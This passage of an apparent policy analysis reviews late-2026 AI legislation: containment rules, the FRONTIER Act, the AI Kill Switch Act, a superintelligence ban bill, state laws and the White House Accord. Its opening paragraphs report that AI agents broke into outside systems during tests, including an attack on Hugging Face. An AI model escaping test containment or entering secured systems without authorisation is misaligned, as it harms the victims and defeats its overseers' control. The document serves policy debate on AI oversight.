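The best-supported findings about internal use concern the break-ins that began during tests in 2026, because victims could confirm some of them. These findings justify containment rules, such as requiring a company to cut a test environment off from the internet or have someone watch the agents while they run. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). If the break-ins turn out to be flukes, such rules will have made companies spend some money on better engineering. If the findings understate the problem, containment that worked on this year's agents may fail on next year's agents.

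The AI Kill Switch Act may not cover these cases at all. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". As Broadband Breakfast points out, the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Lawmakers could fix this by extending the bill to in-house systems and to any test that affects an outsider.

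The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days, while final ones would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed. Short orders suit uncertain evidence, because officials have to justify each renewal with what they have learned since. However, the word "imminent" could exclude dangers that build slowly. If AI gradually speeds up AI research, as METR found at Anthropic, disaster may never look imminent.

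A general halt to training needs the most evidence, because it depends on a forecast about models that don't exist. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the next generation of models will have some dangerous ability, and a 60% chance that safeguards won't be ready if it does. The chance of both is 36%, which in the earlier illustration is just enough to make a halt better than doing nothing, but not better than restricted release. Log-perplexity and time horizons can support a forecast of general progress, but not yet a forecast of which dangerous ability will appear. If the forecast overstates the danger, everybody loses the benefits of the delayed models. If it understates the danger, a halt to training alone won't help, because companies will still have the models they have already trained.

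The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause the training and modification of any system that used at least 10^25 operations and bar companies from deploying unreleased systems in the meantime. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would last until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. It would therefore continue until the hiring and rule-making were done, even if new tests showed much sooner that the danger was small, whereas OpenAI's common limits would at least tie a halt to a measurement.

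The bill's definition of superintelligence might also cover models that companies already have. According to Crowell & Moring, its criteria include the ability to accelerate AI research and to get into secured systems without authorisation, and current models have done both. How much the permanent ban would cover depends on how many of the criteria a system has to meet. If the ban is defended as a precaution against future models, it needs a clearer line between those and current ones.

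### What the law requires in December 2026

No federal statute yet requires developers to tell the US government about the dangerous capabilities of their unreleased models. Three states, the European Union and a voluntary agreement provide for some reporting of this kind.

| Law or agreement | Status | What it requires that bears on unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | A public safety framework that covers internal use; private reports to the state on risks from internal use |
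| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A public safety framework, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed; audits begin in January 2028 | Outside audits of whether a company follows its own safety plan |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; companies choose whether to sign the code | Signatories must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office and provide evaluators with "appropriate" access |
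| White House Accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee |

California's law, as quoted by METR, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, but the developer largely decides what the framework says. The law also defines reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured, which helps explain why lawyers doubted that the July attack was reportable.

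The European rules are stricter on paper, but their main duties apply to companies that put a model on the European market. Lawyers have not settled how far the AI Act applies to a model that a company uses only for its own research.

President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It isn't legally enforceable, so a company that found its external auditor burdensome could drop the auditor and harm only its reputation. The accord may still be useful, because a company that has already hired an auditor has less reason to oppose a law requiring one.

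Federal law could change in 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. METR's study of Anthropic found a real acceleration, but METR couldn't publish most of the evidence for it. Of the current proposals, Trahan's best fits that study, because an audit requirement would let officials see the evidence without forcing the company to reveal it to its rivals. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had published only a summary by late November. The President would also have to sign the bill, and he has so far preferred voluntary measures.

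A federal law could also weaken existing state rules. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. Trahan's revision would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Companies have a fair complaint about following many different sets of rules, but lawmakers know little about which rules work, and they will learn more if Congress lets both Illinois's audits and New York's 72-hour reports go ahead.
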